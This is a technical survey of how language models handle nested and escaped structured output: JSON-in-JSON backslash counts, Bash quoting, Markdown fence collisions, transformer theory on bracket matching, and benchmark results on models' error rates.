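# How reliably language models write deeply nested and multiply escaped output

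## How nesting and escaping work in text that programs read

Structured output is text that a language model writes for a program to read, so it must follow a formal syntax. It includes data in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation, a plain-text format for exchanging data between programs), shell commands (instructions to an operating system), documents in Markdown (plain text that uses punctuation to mark headings, lists and code blocks) and requests to run a tool. These formats are often nested. For example, to put a small Python program on a computer, a model may write the program inside a shell command, and the shell command inside JSON.

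Text written for a program goes first to a parser, software that turns text into data according to a syntax, or rejects it. A human reader can overlook a missing quotation mark, but a parser either stops there or produces data the writer did not intend. In a chat answer, the damage is mostly cosmetic. It is more serious for an AI agent, a model that works through a task by issuing actions that software carries out. It is also more serious for the monitors that some developers set over agents, because a monitor is often a model too, and a parser has to read its verdict on an action before any software can act on it.

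### Delimiters and nesting

A delimiter is a character or sequence that marks where a piece of text begins or ends. Nesting means that one delimited piece lies inside another, as here:

```
{"city": "Paris", "days": [{"high": 21}, {"high": 19}]}
```

In JSON, curly brackets enclose an object, which is a set of named values, and square brackets enclose an array, which is an ordered list. The grammar doesn't limit how deeply objects and arrays can be nested. However, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the JSON standard, allows each parser to set its own limit, so a program may reject a valid document because it is nested too deeply.

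Brackets have different opening and closing forms. Outside a string of text, `[` always opens and `]` always closes, so the parser only has to track which brackets are still open and in what order. The quotation mark is a symmetric delimiter, whose opening and closing forms are identical, so whether it opens or ends a string depends on everything before it. A string in quotation marks also cannot contain another as is, because the second mark ends the first string.

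Markdown has the same difficulty with its code fences, the lines of three or more backticks or tildes that set off a block of code. *Nested Code Fences in Markdown* quotes the CommonMark specification's rule that a block runs until a closing fence of the same character, at least as long as the opening one. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, a benchmark of such failures, point out that the same fence can play three roles in a single answer. It may wrap the whole reply, set off a code example within it, or appear as literal text in an explanation of Markdown. A fence followed by a language name can only open a block, but a bare fence can open or close one, and a bare fence inside the wrapper closes the wrapper if it is long enough. Making the outer fence longer than any fence of the same character inside it prevents this. That requires some planning, because the outer fence is the first line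 of the answer and the inner ones come later.

### Escaping, and how it multiplies

JSON strings can't be enclosed in a longer quotation mark, so they rely on escaping, which marks a character, usually with a backslash in front, so that the parser reads it as content rather than syntax. Inside a string, Bray requires escaping for the quotation mark, the backslash and control characters, including the newline, which is common in code. The short forms are `\"`, `\\` and `\n`. The backslash needs escaping only because the parser would otherwise read it as the start of an escape.

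Take one line of a Windows batch file, a file of commands, with the newline that ends it:

```
cd "C:\temp"
```

The line has thirteen characters, counting the newline, and four of them need attention: two quotation marks, a backslash and the newline. As a JSON string it becomes:

```
"cd \"C:\\temp\"\n"
```

The marks at either end are delimiters. A JSON parser drops them, undoes the four escapes and recovers the thirteen characters.

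Now let that string be a value in an object, and let the text of the whole object be a string inside another object. The arrangement is quite ordinary. In the tool calls that OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes, the arguments arrive as a JSON-encoded string, which the application has to parse separately. The text is then:

```
{"arguments": "{\"line\": \"cd \\\"C:\\\\temp\\\"\\n\"}"}
```

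Quotation marks now have no backslash if they belong to the outer object, one if they belong to the inner object, and three if they belong to the batch file. The batch-file line has an escape depth of two, which means that two parsers in turn will each remove a layer of escaping from it.

Each encoding doubles every backslash already present and puts one new backslash before every quotation mark. If a quotation mark has *q* backslashes in front of it, the next encoding gives it 2*q* + 1. The count therefore runs 0, 1, 3, 7, which is 2ⁿ − 1 at depth *n* (after *n* encodings). A literal backslash doubles each time, giving 2ⁿ backslashes. The first encoding replaces a line break with one backslash and the letter n. Later encodings double only the backslash, so from depth 1 onward there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ backslashes before the letter.

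| Escape depth (JSON in JSON) | Backslashes before a quotation mark | Backslashes for one literal backslash | Backslashes before the n of a newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none (a real line break) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 16 |

At depth five, the thirteen characters become 122, 110 of them backslashes. These figures assume the short escapes. JSON also lets a quotation mark be written as its numeric code, `\u0022`, which grows as slowly as the newline does, but code rarely contains that form.

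Ordinary software doesn't count backslashes, because a serializer, the routine that turns data into text, applies the escaping rule one layer at a time and gets it right at any depth. In *QuoteBench*, a benchmark of shell commands written by language models, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took commands that models had already written and passed each one through a JSON string. The share of tasks that succeeded fell by 51.8 to 66.1 percentage points, depending on the model, when the commands were not escaped, but did not fall when a correct serializer was used. A model that writes several layers without a serializer must produce the right number of backslashes itself.

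One backslash too many or too few matters because a quotation mark is part of the content after an odd number of backslashes but ends the string after an even number, leaving whatever follows outside it. Errors in newlines are less obvious. In the two-layer example, the correct form is `\\n`. If the model writes `\n`, the outer parser produces a real line break inside the inner string, which a strict parser rejects. (Bray permits parsers to accept more than the grammar, so a lenient one might accept the line break and produce the right text by luck.) If the model writes `\\\\n`, both parsers succeed, but the batch file receives a backslash and a letter n instead of a line break.

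Shells follow other rules. A shell is the program that interprets typed commands, and Bash is a widely used one. According to GNU's *Double Quotes*, a page of the Bash manual, a backslash between double quotes is special only before a dollar sign, a backtick, another backslash, a quotation mark or a newline. Before anything else it simply stays where it is. The dollar sign and the backtick keep their powers inside the quotes, so Bash may replace part of the text with the value of a variable or the output of a command, something JSON has no counterpart for. As a double-quoted shell argument, the example is:

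```
"cd \"C:\temp\"
"
```

Inside double quotes in Bash, each double quotation mark in the text takes a backslash, as in JSON, but a newline is written as an actual line break. The backslash before `temp` does not need to be doubled, because t is not one of the characters that a backslash escapes there, although `\\temp` would produce the same text. Outside quotes, a backslash makes the next character literal, as GNU's *Escape Character* explains, so Bash would reduce `C:\temp` to `C:temp`.

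If the JSON form of the line is put inside double quotes in Bash, Bash decodes `\"` and `\\` correctly but leaves `\n` unchanged. The argument then ends in a backslash and an n instead of a newline, and Bash reports no error. So there is no formula for escaping text nested in a mix of formats, and the writer has to know which parsers will read the text and in which order.

### From tokens to an action

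A language model produces text in tokens, chunks of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the surrounding software selects one and appends it. Constrained decoding blocks the selection of tokens that would break a grammar. The model does not revise earlier tokens, so the length of an opening fence is fixed once the model writes it. Tokens need not line up with syntax, so one token may hold a closing quotation mark and the comma after it, or several backslashes.

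Some of the tokens a model writes form a tool call, a structured request to run a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model runs nothing itself. The harness, the software around the model, executes the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until the model gives an answer without a tool call or something else stops it, such as a token limit.

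Suppose an agent's task includes creating the batch file on a Linux machine. The arguments of its tool call might read:

```
{"command": "printf '%s' \"cd \\\"C:\\temp\\\"\n\" > go.bat"}
```

This mixes one layer of JSON with one layer of Bash. The quotation marks around the path carry three backslashes, just as in JSON inside JSON, but the backslash before `temp` appears twice instead of four times, and the newline has one backslash instead of two. A JSON parser reads the arguments and hands on this command:

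```
printf '%s' "cd \"C:\temp\"
" > go.bat
```

Before the command runs, the harness may apply schema validation, which checks the parsed data against a declared list of fields, types and limits. In OpenAI's weather example, the schema requires a location and a unit, accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as the unit, and forbids extra fields. Validation can check much less for a shell tool. Anthropic's *Bash tool* page documents a tool that takes a `command` string and an optional request to restart the session. The schema accepts any string as the command, so validation covers the JSON but not the shell syntax inside it.

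The Bash shell then removes the backslashes before the inner quotation marks, keeps the one before `temp`, and passes the line to `printf`, which writes it into `go.bat`. The command prints nothing to the screen, so the model receives an empty result, as it would if the line written to the file were damaged.

The number of parsers between the model and the machine varies by harness. Li and colleagues read the source code of six public agent systems. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passes the model's string to a shell as an argument. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, types the string into a running shell. AutoGen, a similar toolkit from Microsoft, saves generated code to a temporary file and runs it, which avoids a layer of quoting. OpenHands splits the command into words and starts the program without a shell. Some commands add another parser. For example, a command that logs in to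 another computer and runs something there sends its text through a second shell, which the model has to account for even though it isn't in the tool's schema.

A harness can also add delimiters and parsers. Anthropic's sample code keeps one Bash process open and, after each command, prints a line containing a long random identifier to mark where the output ends. Because the identifier is random, a command's own output is very unlikely to contain the marker by accident. But the code prints the marker by sending an ordinary `echo` command after the model's text. If the model leaves a quotation mark open, Bash reads the `echo` line as more of the quoted text, the marker never appears, and the session waits until a timeout ends it.

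The same page includes an optional safety check that would stop this command first. It splits the command into words with a Python library and refuses to run anything the library cannot parse. However, the library sometimes splits commands differently from Bash. In `cat data.txt|grep x`, the library treats `data.txt|grep` as a single word, while Bash reads two commands joined by a pipe, which feeds the output of the first into the second. Anthropic describes the check as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and relies on isolating the whole session for control. In general, a check that reads a command with one parser may approve something different from what another parser then runs.

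### Four outcomes

Failures in this chain have been classified in several ways.

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies 36 kinds of agent failure, collected from 55 studies, by the component where each arises. It has separate entries for output that fails validation, failed tool invocations and malformed responses from other software. The classification is meant to help choose a repair once software has raised an error. For structured output, it also matters whether any software detects the error at all, so four outcomes need separate names.

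A parse failure is output that the parser rejects. In `{"line": "cd "C:\\temp"\n"}`, the unescaped quote after `cd` ends the string, and the parser finds a C where it needs a comma or a closing brace. Incomplete output also fails to parse, for instance when the model reaches its token limit with brackets still open. Some parse failures are caused by how the output is delivered rather than by the model. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* page describes a faster mode that passes tool arguments on as they arrive, without first checking the JSON, and warns developers to expect invalid or partial input.

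Output that violates a schema parses correctly but does not match the declared fields, types or limits. For example, a weather request with "kelvin" as its unit is valid JSON, but it violates a schema that doesn't allow that unit. The harness can detect both parse errors and schema violations, report them to the model and ask for another attempt.

Silent corruption is output that parses but delivers the wrong content. Dropping one backslash from the single-layer example gives `"cd \"C:\temp\"\n"`. This is still valid JSON, because `\t` is the escape for a tab. It also passes a schema that requires a string, but the path now consists of `C:`, a tab and `emp`. If the folder had been called `src`, the same mistake would have caused a parse failure, because `\s` is not a valid escape in JSON.

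Shells give even less warning. One QuoteBench task asks for a file that includes the word "date" between backticks. If that text is passed to `echo` in double quotes, Bash runs the `date` program and writes its output into the file instead. Programs report success to the shell by returning zero, but between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed executions in Li and colleagues' tests still returned zero. A harness that relies on the return code can therefore miss close to half of such failures. The tasks are deliberately full of awkward characters, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents go wrong in everyday work.

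In the fourth outcome, the syntax is correct but the content is wrong. For example, the model writes a correctly escaped command that changes the directory to `C:\tmp` when the user asked for `C:\temp`. The parser reads the command correctly, so better escaping would not fix the error.

This looks much like silent corruption, because in both cases the file is wrong and no error appears. Li and colleagues separate the two by running the same stored model-written command twice, first directly and then through an extra layer of shell quoting. If the command fails only the second time, the added parser caused the failure, but if it fails both times, it was wrong before it reached that parser. When the researchers escaped the stored commands correctly for the extra layer, all 448 gave the same result as in the direct run, including the 33 that had failed there.

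## What theory says about matching brackets and counting backslashes

Writing nested text requires keeping track of every open bracket, however far back it is. Reading an escape requires a much shorter memory, because a JSON parser uses only the backslashes directly before a quotation mark in a string to determine whether the mark ends the string. Theorists have worked out in some detail what language models can do with brackets, and the same tools apply to backslashes.

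### Dyck languages

The Dyck language Dyck-*k* is the set of all correctly nested strings of *k* types of bracket. A string belongs to Dyck-*k* if it is empty, or if it consists of an opening bracket, a Dyck-*k* string, a closing bracket of the same type and another Dyck-*k* string. With round and square brackets, `([])` and `()[]` belong to Dyck-2, while `([)]` and `(()` do not.

To check one type of bracket, it is enough to keep a counter that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. The string is correct if the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero. Dyck-2 has two types of bracket, and a separate counter for each type is not enough. For `([)]`, both counters stay at or above zero and end at zero, even though the brackets cross. Checking Dyck-2 also requires tracking the order in which brackets were opened, which can be done using a stack,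 a list where items are added and removed only at the top.

| Read so far | Stack (top at the right) | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `([` | `( [` | `]` |
| `([]` | `(` | `)` |
| `([])` | empty | none |

In `([)]`, the third symbol is a round bracket while the top of the stack is a square one, so the string fails there.

The depth at any point is the number of brackets on the stack. Dyck-*k*-*D* contains only the strings whose depth never exceeds *D*. This limit makes the number of possible stacks finite, at 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᴰ. JSON has two types of bracket, so a limit of ten leaves 2,047 stacks. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, can have one state for each stack. Without a limit, as in JSON's grammar, no fixed number of states is enough.

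Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) explain in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* why a language made only of brackets is worth studying. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that one can obtain every context-free language from a Dyck language by adding finite-state restrictions and replacing symbols. JSON's syntax is context-free, so a network that cannot match brackets cannot fully handle JSON.

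### What self-attention can match

Most large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a series of layers. In each layer, self-attention lets every position collect information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Attention scores the other positions for relevance. Soft attention, which real models use, averages information from those positions, weighted by their scores. Hard attention, a simplification common in proofs, uses only the position with the highest score. A transformer has no built-in stack, and it runs through the same number of layers to produce each token, however long the text is.

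Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no hard-attention transformer of fixed size can recognize even Dyck-1 at every length. For any such network, Hahn shows how to fix a small share of the input symbols so that they capture its attention. The output then depends on at most *c* of the remaining symbols, where *c* does not grow with input length. For Dyck-1, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, then fixes up to a tenth more to capture attention. The remaining symbols still determine whether the brackets balance, but the output depends on so few of them that the network must make mistakes on long enough strings.

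The proof also covers parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a network that ignores one digit fails. Checking that a string contains only ones is easier, because a single zero makes the answer no and attention can search for it. Hahn's method works only for languages in which fixing a small share of the symbols cannot determine the answer.

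The theorem assumes that the number of layers and attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) stays fixed while the input grows without bound. For soft attention, Hahn also assumes that the functions inside the network are smooth, and the result is weaker. As Yao and colleagues summarize it, a soft-attention transformer cannot reach perfect cross-entropy on an unlimited Dyck language if there is a limit on how fast its output can change with its input. Its predicted probabilities are never exactly right, though it may still rank the correct bracket first. The theorem does not cover a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, because such a model can take more steps than the input has symbols.

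### Cancelling pairs one level at a time

With a depth limit, the impossibility disappears. Yao and colleagues prove that a hard-attention transformer with *D* + 1 layers recognizes Dyck-*k*-*D* at any length. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer programs, work through the case of one bracket type and depth two on the string `(())(()())`:

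```
(())(()())    input
(  )(    )    after the first round
              after the second round
```

The first round cancels every pair in which the opening bracket stands directly before its closing bracket. The second round cancels the pairs that now have no uncancelled brackets between them. For *k* bracket types and depth *D*, the network runs *D* such rounds and checks in each comparison that the types agree. It accepts the string if no brackets are left.

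The cancelling relies on an attention score. Each position *j* in a string of length *n* stores *j*/*n* and a bit *m* that becomes 1 once the bracket there is matched. To find the nearest unmatched bracket on its left, a position scores every earlier position as *j*/*n* − *m*. Only unmatched brackets score above zero, and their scores rise with *j*, so the nearest one scores highest. A second attention head finds the nearest unmatched bracket on the right. The number of layers depends on the nesting depth, not the length of the text.

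This design suits checking finished text, because each bracket attends to text on both sides. A language model generating text can attend only to what comes before. For that case, Yao and colleagues give a construction with just two layers of soft attention, whatever the depth limit. The first layer computes the depth at every position. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one a closing bracket written next must match. After `[{}{}`, for example, the depth is one and the last bracket to open at depth one was `[`, so a closing bracket written next must be `]`.

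Both constructions need numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, because the network has to tell positions apart. This requirement is modest, since about 20 bits are enough to number a million positions. Yao and colleagues add that the two-layer design can handle unlimited depth if the network also receives the length of the input. Hahn's soft-attention limit does not apply to this design because layer normalization, a standard rescaling step in transformers, is not smooth in the way Hahn assumed. The architecture can therefore handle the nesting found in ordinary structured output, but this does not establish whether training finds such a solution.

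### Escaping as a finite-state problem

Inside a JSON string, a parser needs only two states to handle backslashes:

| State | Next is a backslash | Next is a quotation mark | Next is another character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | go to Pending | the string ends | ordinary text, stay in Ready |
| Pending | a literal backslash, go to Ready | the mark is content, go to Ready | an escape such as `\n`, go to Ready |

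Each backslash in a run flips the machine from one state to the other, so a quotation mark is escaped if the run directly before it has an odd length. This is a local parity question, because the count restarts after any character that isn't a backslash. If a letter comes directly before the quotation mark, the mark is not escaped, whatever came earlier. Hahn notes in a footnote that the parity result extends only to a certain class of finite-state languages. The backslash check is not in that class. A hard-attention head can find the nearest character to the left that is not a backslash. If that character and the quotation mark are both at even positions or both at odd positions, the run between them is odd. The network therefore needs only position information that distinguishes odd from even.

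A position in a JSON document is inside a string if the number of unescaped quotation marks before it is odd, which is a parity over all the preceding text. One missing mark therefore reverses the result for every later position. Valid JSON offers hints, since an opening mark usually follows a colon, a comma or a bracket, but these can mislead because a string may contain the same characters. Bracket matching also depends on this parity, because a bracket inside a string is not syntax.

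Greater escape depth adds states. When JSON is nested in JSON, each parser treats a quotation mark as content only if an odd number of backslashes precedes it, and halves that number, rounding down. If a mark follows five backslashes, the first parser treats it as content and leaves two backslashes. Because two is even, the second parser ends its string there. With three parsers, a mark after 0, 2, 4 or 6 backslashes ends a string for the first parser, a mark after 1 or 5 for the second, and a mark after 3 for the third. A mark after 7 is content for all three.

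Each parser in effect reads one binary digit of the length of a run of backslashes. A machine that follows *n* parsers has to track that length modulo 2ⁿ, which takes 2ⁿ states, or 8 at depth three and 32 at depth five. Storing the state takes only *n* bits, so each layer adds one bit of memory even though it doubles the number of states.

Writing escaped output is harder than reading it. Before the model writes a quotation mark, it has to work out from the stack how many strings enclose the mark, then write exactly the right number of backslashes. The table above does not apply to a layer of Bash, which has different escaping rules.

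All this treats each character as a separate symbol, but a language model works with tokens. Suppose its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has single tokens for two backslashes, for four backslashes, and for a backslash followed by a quotation mark. A quotation mark preceded by seven backslashes may then become three tokens: four backslashes, two backslashes, and the last backslash with the quotation mark. The model receives each token as an ID number that doesn't indicate how many characters the token contains, so it has to learn this from its training text.

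In principle, merging does little harm, because a finite-state machine can read the merged tokens with the same states as before and one rule per token. But training has to supply a correct rule for every merged token, including rare ones. A wrong choice also causes a larger error. If the model selects the two-backslash token where it needed the four-backslash one, the quotation mark has five backslashes before it instead of seven, and the second parser ends its string too early. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to run the same escaping task with tokenizers that merge these characters and tokenizers that don't.

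### What trained transformers learn

A transformer may be able to represent a solution that it never learns in training. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2023) tests whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which tasks networks can still do on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of machine that recognizes them, with finite-state machines at the bottom and stack machines one step up. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories specific to transformers.

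For the Dyck languages, a network had to list every symbol that could legally come next after each prefix of a string, and an answer counted only if every list was right. The main experiment used transformers with four layers and up to 65,536 training strings, with five random starting points for each setting. Altabaa and colleagues measured size in bracket pairs for the Dyck languages and in digits for parity, and they called a task solved at a given size if at least one run reached 90% on new strings. In another experiment, they trained networks on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and position encoding (the way a transformer represents word order). They also gave the tasks to five large language models with reasoning switched off.

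| Task | Theories that predict success | Solved at size 256 after training at that size | Solved up to 256 after training up to 32 | Solved by a large model at size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | 6 of 6 | yes | no | no |
| Dyck-1, no depth limit | 3 of 6 | no | yes, in 1 of 135 runs | no |
| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | 6 of 6 | yes | no | no |
| Dyck-2, no depth limit | 2 of 6 | no | no | no |
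| Parity | 3 of 7 | no | no | no |

The first results column agrees with the theory of bounded depth. Without a depth limit, the networks solved both Dyck languages only up to 64 pairs. The researchers drew strings at random from all those of a given size, so longer strings were also deeper. By the standard formula, they reached about 13 levels on average at 64 pairs and 27 at 256. Few JSON documents nest that deeply. The failures on longer strings matter more in practice, because even with shallow nesting, no network trained on up to 32 pairs stayed reliable up to 256.

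The networks failed at parity for a different reason. There are only 256 strings of eight binary digits, few enough to memorize, but networks given 65,536 training examples of that length scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on examples they had trained on. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is training, not what the architecture can represent. The result does not apply directly to backslashes, because the same networks did learn parity over two or three positions when those positions were fixed, though not when the input named them. A short run of backslashes looks more like the fixed case, since it always comes directly before its quotation mark, but the study has no task of exactly that form.

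The large models' failures are hard to interpret because a model could have tracked the brackets perfectly and still failed at writing the answer. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks at size 128 but still failed on the Dyck languages. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this failure to the answer format. For 128 pairs of brackets, a correct answer was a JSON array of 257 lists, each holding brackets as quoted strings, and they marked invalid JSON as wrong.

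### Information a network holds and information it uses

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked inside small transformers with two layers and one attention head, trained on strings with twenty bracket types and a maximum depth of ten. The transformers chose the right closing bracket 98.2% to 100% of the time when it came at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

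Sharma and colleagues first tried to read the current depth and the top of the stack from the networks. A probe, a simple statistical model fitted to a network's internal activations, estimated the depth with a correlation of 0.67. The attention weights showed the top of the stack, because the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on that bracket.

They then intervened in the networks on harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and a depth of up to 18. Deleting the depth information that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the top of the stack reduced it by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen link. In one training run of the basic model, the first layer attended to the top of the stack instead, so the solution is not unique.

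The separation is not complete, however. When Sharma and colleagues removed the decoded directions from the vectors that determine attention scores, the share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Some of the decoded information evidently helps steer attention, much as depth does in Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction. Even so, decoding the right depth from a model with a probe is weak evidence that the model will write the right closing bracket. Sharma and colleagues did not test larger networks.

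### Reasoning models on longer bracket strings

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can keep a stack in its output. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five such models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that other developers had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to determine whether a string of up to 500 brackets of three types was properly nested. The test used 100 strings of each length, and a model could write up to 75,000 tokens per string.

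Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length, toward a floor. Laber and colleagues measure the decline by the number of brackets over which a model's accuracy above its floor shrinks to about 37% of its starting value. At the recommended sampling setting, this number was between 27 and 45 for all five models and hardly grew with model size. At 100 brackets, a model therefore kept about a tenth or less of its initial accuracy above the floor. The larger models ended up near 50%, the same as guessing, and the smaller ones near zero because they often gave no answer.

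These figures depend on giving each model its own floor. If all the models share one floor, the scale rises from 32 brackets for the smallest model to 362 for the largest, which would suggest that size helps a lot. The version with separate floors predicts held-out results much better, so the small effect of size is more credible for this task.

A model could also pass the test just by counting brackets. Laber and colleagues made every incorrect string by deleting one bracket from a correct one, which leaves an odd number, and they included no strings like `([)]`. They checked for this shortcut and found that nearly all the larger models' answers mention a stack, which suggests that the models tried to follow the nesting. If so, the decline probably reflects slips in a long written procedure more than an inability to match bracket types. Correct answers for medium-length strings averaged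 about 3,900 to 6,100 tokens, and doubling the length of the string made the answers about one and a half times as long.

### From bracket strings to real code

Random bracket strings lack many of the cues that help a model match brackets in code. Indentation and field names often indicate which structure is open, and a model can learn these regularities from millions of files. It may therefore close brackets reliably in ordinary code and still fail on a random string of the same depth. A model could also handle random strings but fail on code, because quotation marks, comments and embedded languages can each change which characters count as brackets.

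Results from small transformers also may not carry over to large models. In Altabaa and colleagues' tests, the small networks learned to decide which of two digits was more common, but the large models failed at this on long inputs. The large models could find a given link in a list of links, which the small networks failed to learn from final answers alone. Altabaa and colleagues list tokenization and training data among the likely reasons but did not vary either. Their prompts put spaces between the brackets, while Laber and colleagues' sample prompt has none, which allows a tokenizer to merge adjacent brackets. Laber and colleagues acknowledge that differences among their five models' tokenizers may have affected the comparison.

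The bracket strings in these three studies contain no escaped characters. The finite-state account shows that a transformer could in principle count backslashes at any fixed escape depth. Only tests with real commands can measure how often a large model miscounts them.

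## Experiments on nested delimiters and deep documents

Lee and Kang built LatentMD to measure how often language models get the boundaries of Markdown code blocks wrong, and added small comparison tests in Python and JSON. Four other benchmarks test whole documents, mostly JSON that must match a schema. The results seem to conflict, because JSON parsed every time in Lee and Kang's tests, even with five or more levels of nesting, but in one of the other benchmarks a model produced invalid JSON for 13.2% of its records.

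### Three ways to break a Markdown document

LatentMD has 4,179 prompts, and 2,160 of them form its main grid. Each prompt in the grid is a request for a Markdown document about a programming task. Lee and Kang used 180 tasks in twelve languages and formats, and combined each task with every pairing of three wrapping conditions and four kinds of content. The prompt forbids a code fence around the whole reply, requires one, or gives no instruction about it. The document must contain one code example, an example together with its raw Markdown source, raw source in at least two places, or code alongside a table, a quotation and a numbered list.

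The nine models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Lee and Kang switched reasoning off, took the most probable token at each step and discarded answers that reached the token limit.

An outer fence is safe only if it is longer than every run of the same character inside it. Lee and Kang sort violations into three types. In a premature closure, an inner fence ends the wrapper too soon:

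````
```markdown
Install it with:
```
pip install demo
```
````

The second fence was supposed to open a nested block for the command, but it has no language name and is as long as the first, so it closes the wrapper. The command becomes ordinary text, and the last fence opens a block that never closes.

An unclosed fence leaves the wrapper open at the end of the reply:

````
```markdown
# Setup
Run the installer.
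````

Models rarely stopped as abruptly as in this sample. In nearly all the unclosed outputs, the model closed at least one inner block but then wrote too few closing delimiters for the remaining blocks.

A latent collision is harder to see:

````
```markdown
# Setup
```python
print("ready")
```
Now restart.
```
````

Markdown does not nest code blocks, so the fence labelled `python` in this output is just text inside the outer block, and the next bare fence closes that block. "Now restart." falls outside it, and the last fence opens a new block. The output still passes Lee and Kang's balance check, which pairs the fences as they were evidently meant to pair. Four backticks on the first and last lines would keep the whole document in one block.

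Lee and Kang score content separately from boundaries. An output passes on content if it has at least two headings, a code block labelled with the right language and as many raw-source samples as the prompt required. These checks are loose, since they don't test whether the code works. Lee and Kang can still use them to count outputs that look complete but have a broken boundary.

### How much depends on the wrapper

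Of 19,128 valid outputs in the main grid, 38.0% had correct content but a broken boundary. Two thirds of all outputs passed the content checks, so more than half of those that passed had a broken boundary. When Lee and Kang added a keyword check of whether the document covered its task, the 38.0% share fell to 33.1%.

The wrapper is the main factor in whether a boundary breaks. 95.5% of outputs had a broken boundary when the prompt required a wrapper, compared with 8.1% when the prompt forbade one and the model obeyed. The same pattern holds task by task. In 4,509 pairs, a model succeeded with a wrapper forbidden and failed with one required, while the reverse happened in only four pairs.

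Prompts with no instruction about wrapping are closer to ordinary use. Models still added a wrapper in 36.9% of these replies, and 85.8% of the wrapped replies had correct content but a broken boundary, compared with 8.3% of the unwrapped replies. Claude Sonnet 4 never added a wrapper to these replies, and none of them had a broken boundary. When the prompt required a wrapper, 99.9% of its replies had a broken boundary. A model can therefore have a low failure rate on ordinary prompts because it avoids nested fences, even if it can't write them reliably.

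A model can also have a low rate of broken outputs with correct content because its content is often wrong. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest rate, at 1.4%, and Gemma-3-27B had the highest, at 73.8%, but only 15.5% of Gemma-2-9B's outputs passed the content checks.

### Why models choose the wrong fence

Models write the outer fence first, so they may make it too short because they cannot plan that far ahead. To test this, Lee and Kang told the models to use three, four or five backticks for the inner fences. Even with this information, eight of the nine models almost never made the outer fence longer than the inner ones. Most used three backticks whatever the prompt specified. When told to use four inside, Llama-3.1-70B also used four outside in 68.1% of its replies, which is one too few. GPT-4o did best, with a safe outer fence in 13.2%, 0% and 41.7% of replies for three, four and five inner backticks.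 Habit seems to explain these results better than an inability to plan ahead.

An instruction to use tildes instead of backticks raised the share of outputs with correct boundaries from 7.2% to 37.0%. With an instruction to use four backticks for the outer fence, the share was 32.4%, compared with 10.3% for three.

Boundaries were correct in only 22.2% of outputs when the prompt specified backticks for the outer fence and tildes for the inner one, and in 35.3% with the two reversed. Fences made of different characters cannot close each other, and Lee and Kang conclude that collisions are not the only source of failure. But most of these outputs also failed the check on fence length, which applies only to runs of the outer fence's own character. This suggests that the models often used the same character for both fences despite the instruction. If so, the experiment understates how well mixed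 delimiters would work if a program inserted them.

Lee and Kang also tried three hints in the prompt. With no hint, 96% of outputs failed on average.

| Hint | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|
| One example of correct nesting | −8 points |
| The rule that outer fences must be longer than inner ones | −23 points |
| "Use at least 4 backticks for your outermost fence" | −30.9 points |

The most specific hint worked best, but about 65% of outputs were still broken on average across models, and the hint is wrong for any document that already contains a fence of four backticks. Some of the largest models failed less than 10% of the time with this hint, while no hint made much difference to the two mid-sized ones.

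### Newer models and real requests

Lee and Kang later ran the same grid on seven newer models, the most recent of them current in July 2026.

| Model | Broken boundary when a wrapper was required | Wrapper added without instruction | Correct content but broken boundary, whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine earlier models | 95.5% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.0% | 5.1% | 28.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 98.0% | 6.4% | 25.7% |
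| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.6% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.7% | 0.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.6% | 0.6% | 29.6% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 97.5% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.7% | 0.4% | 10.3% |

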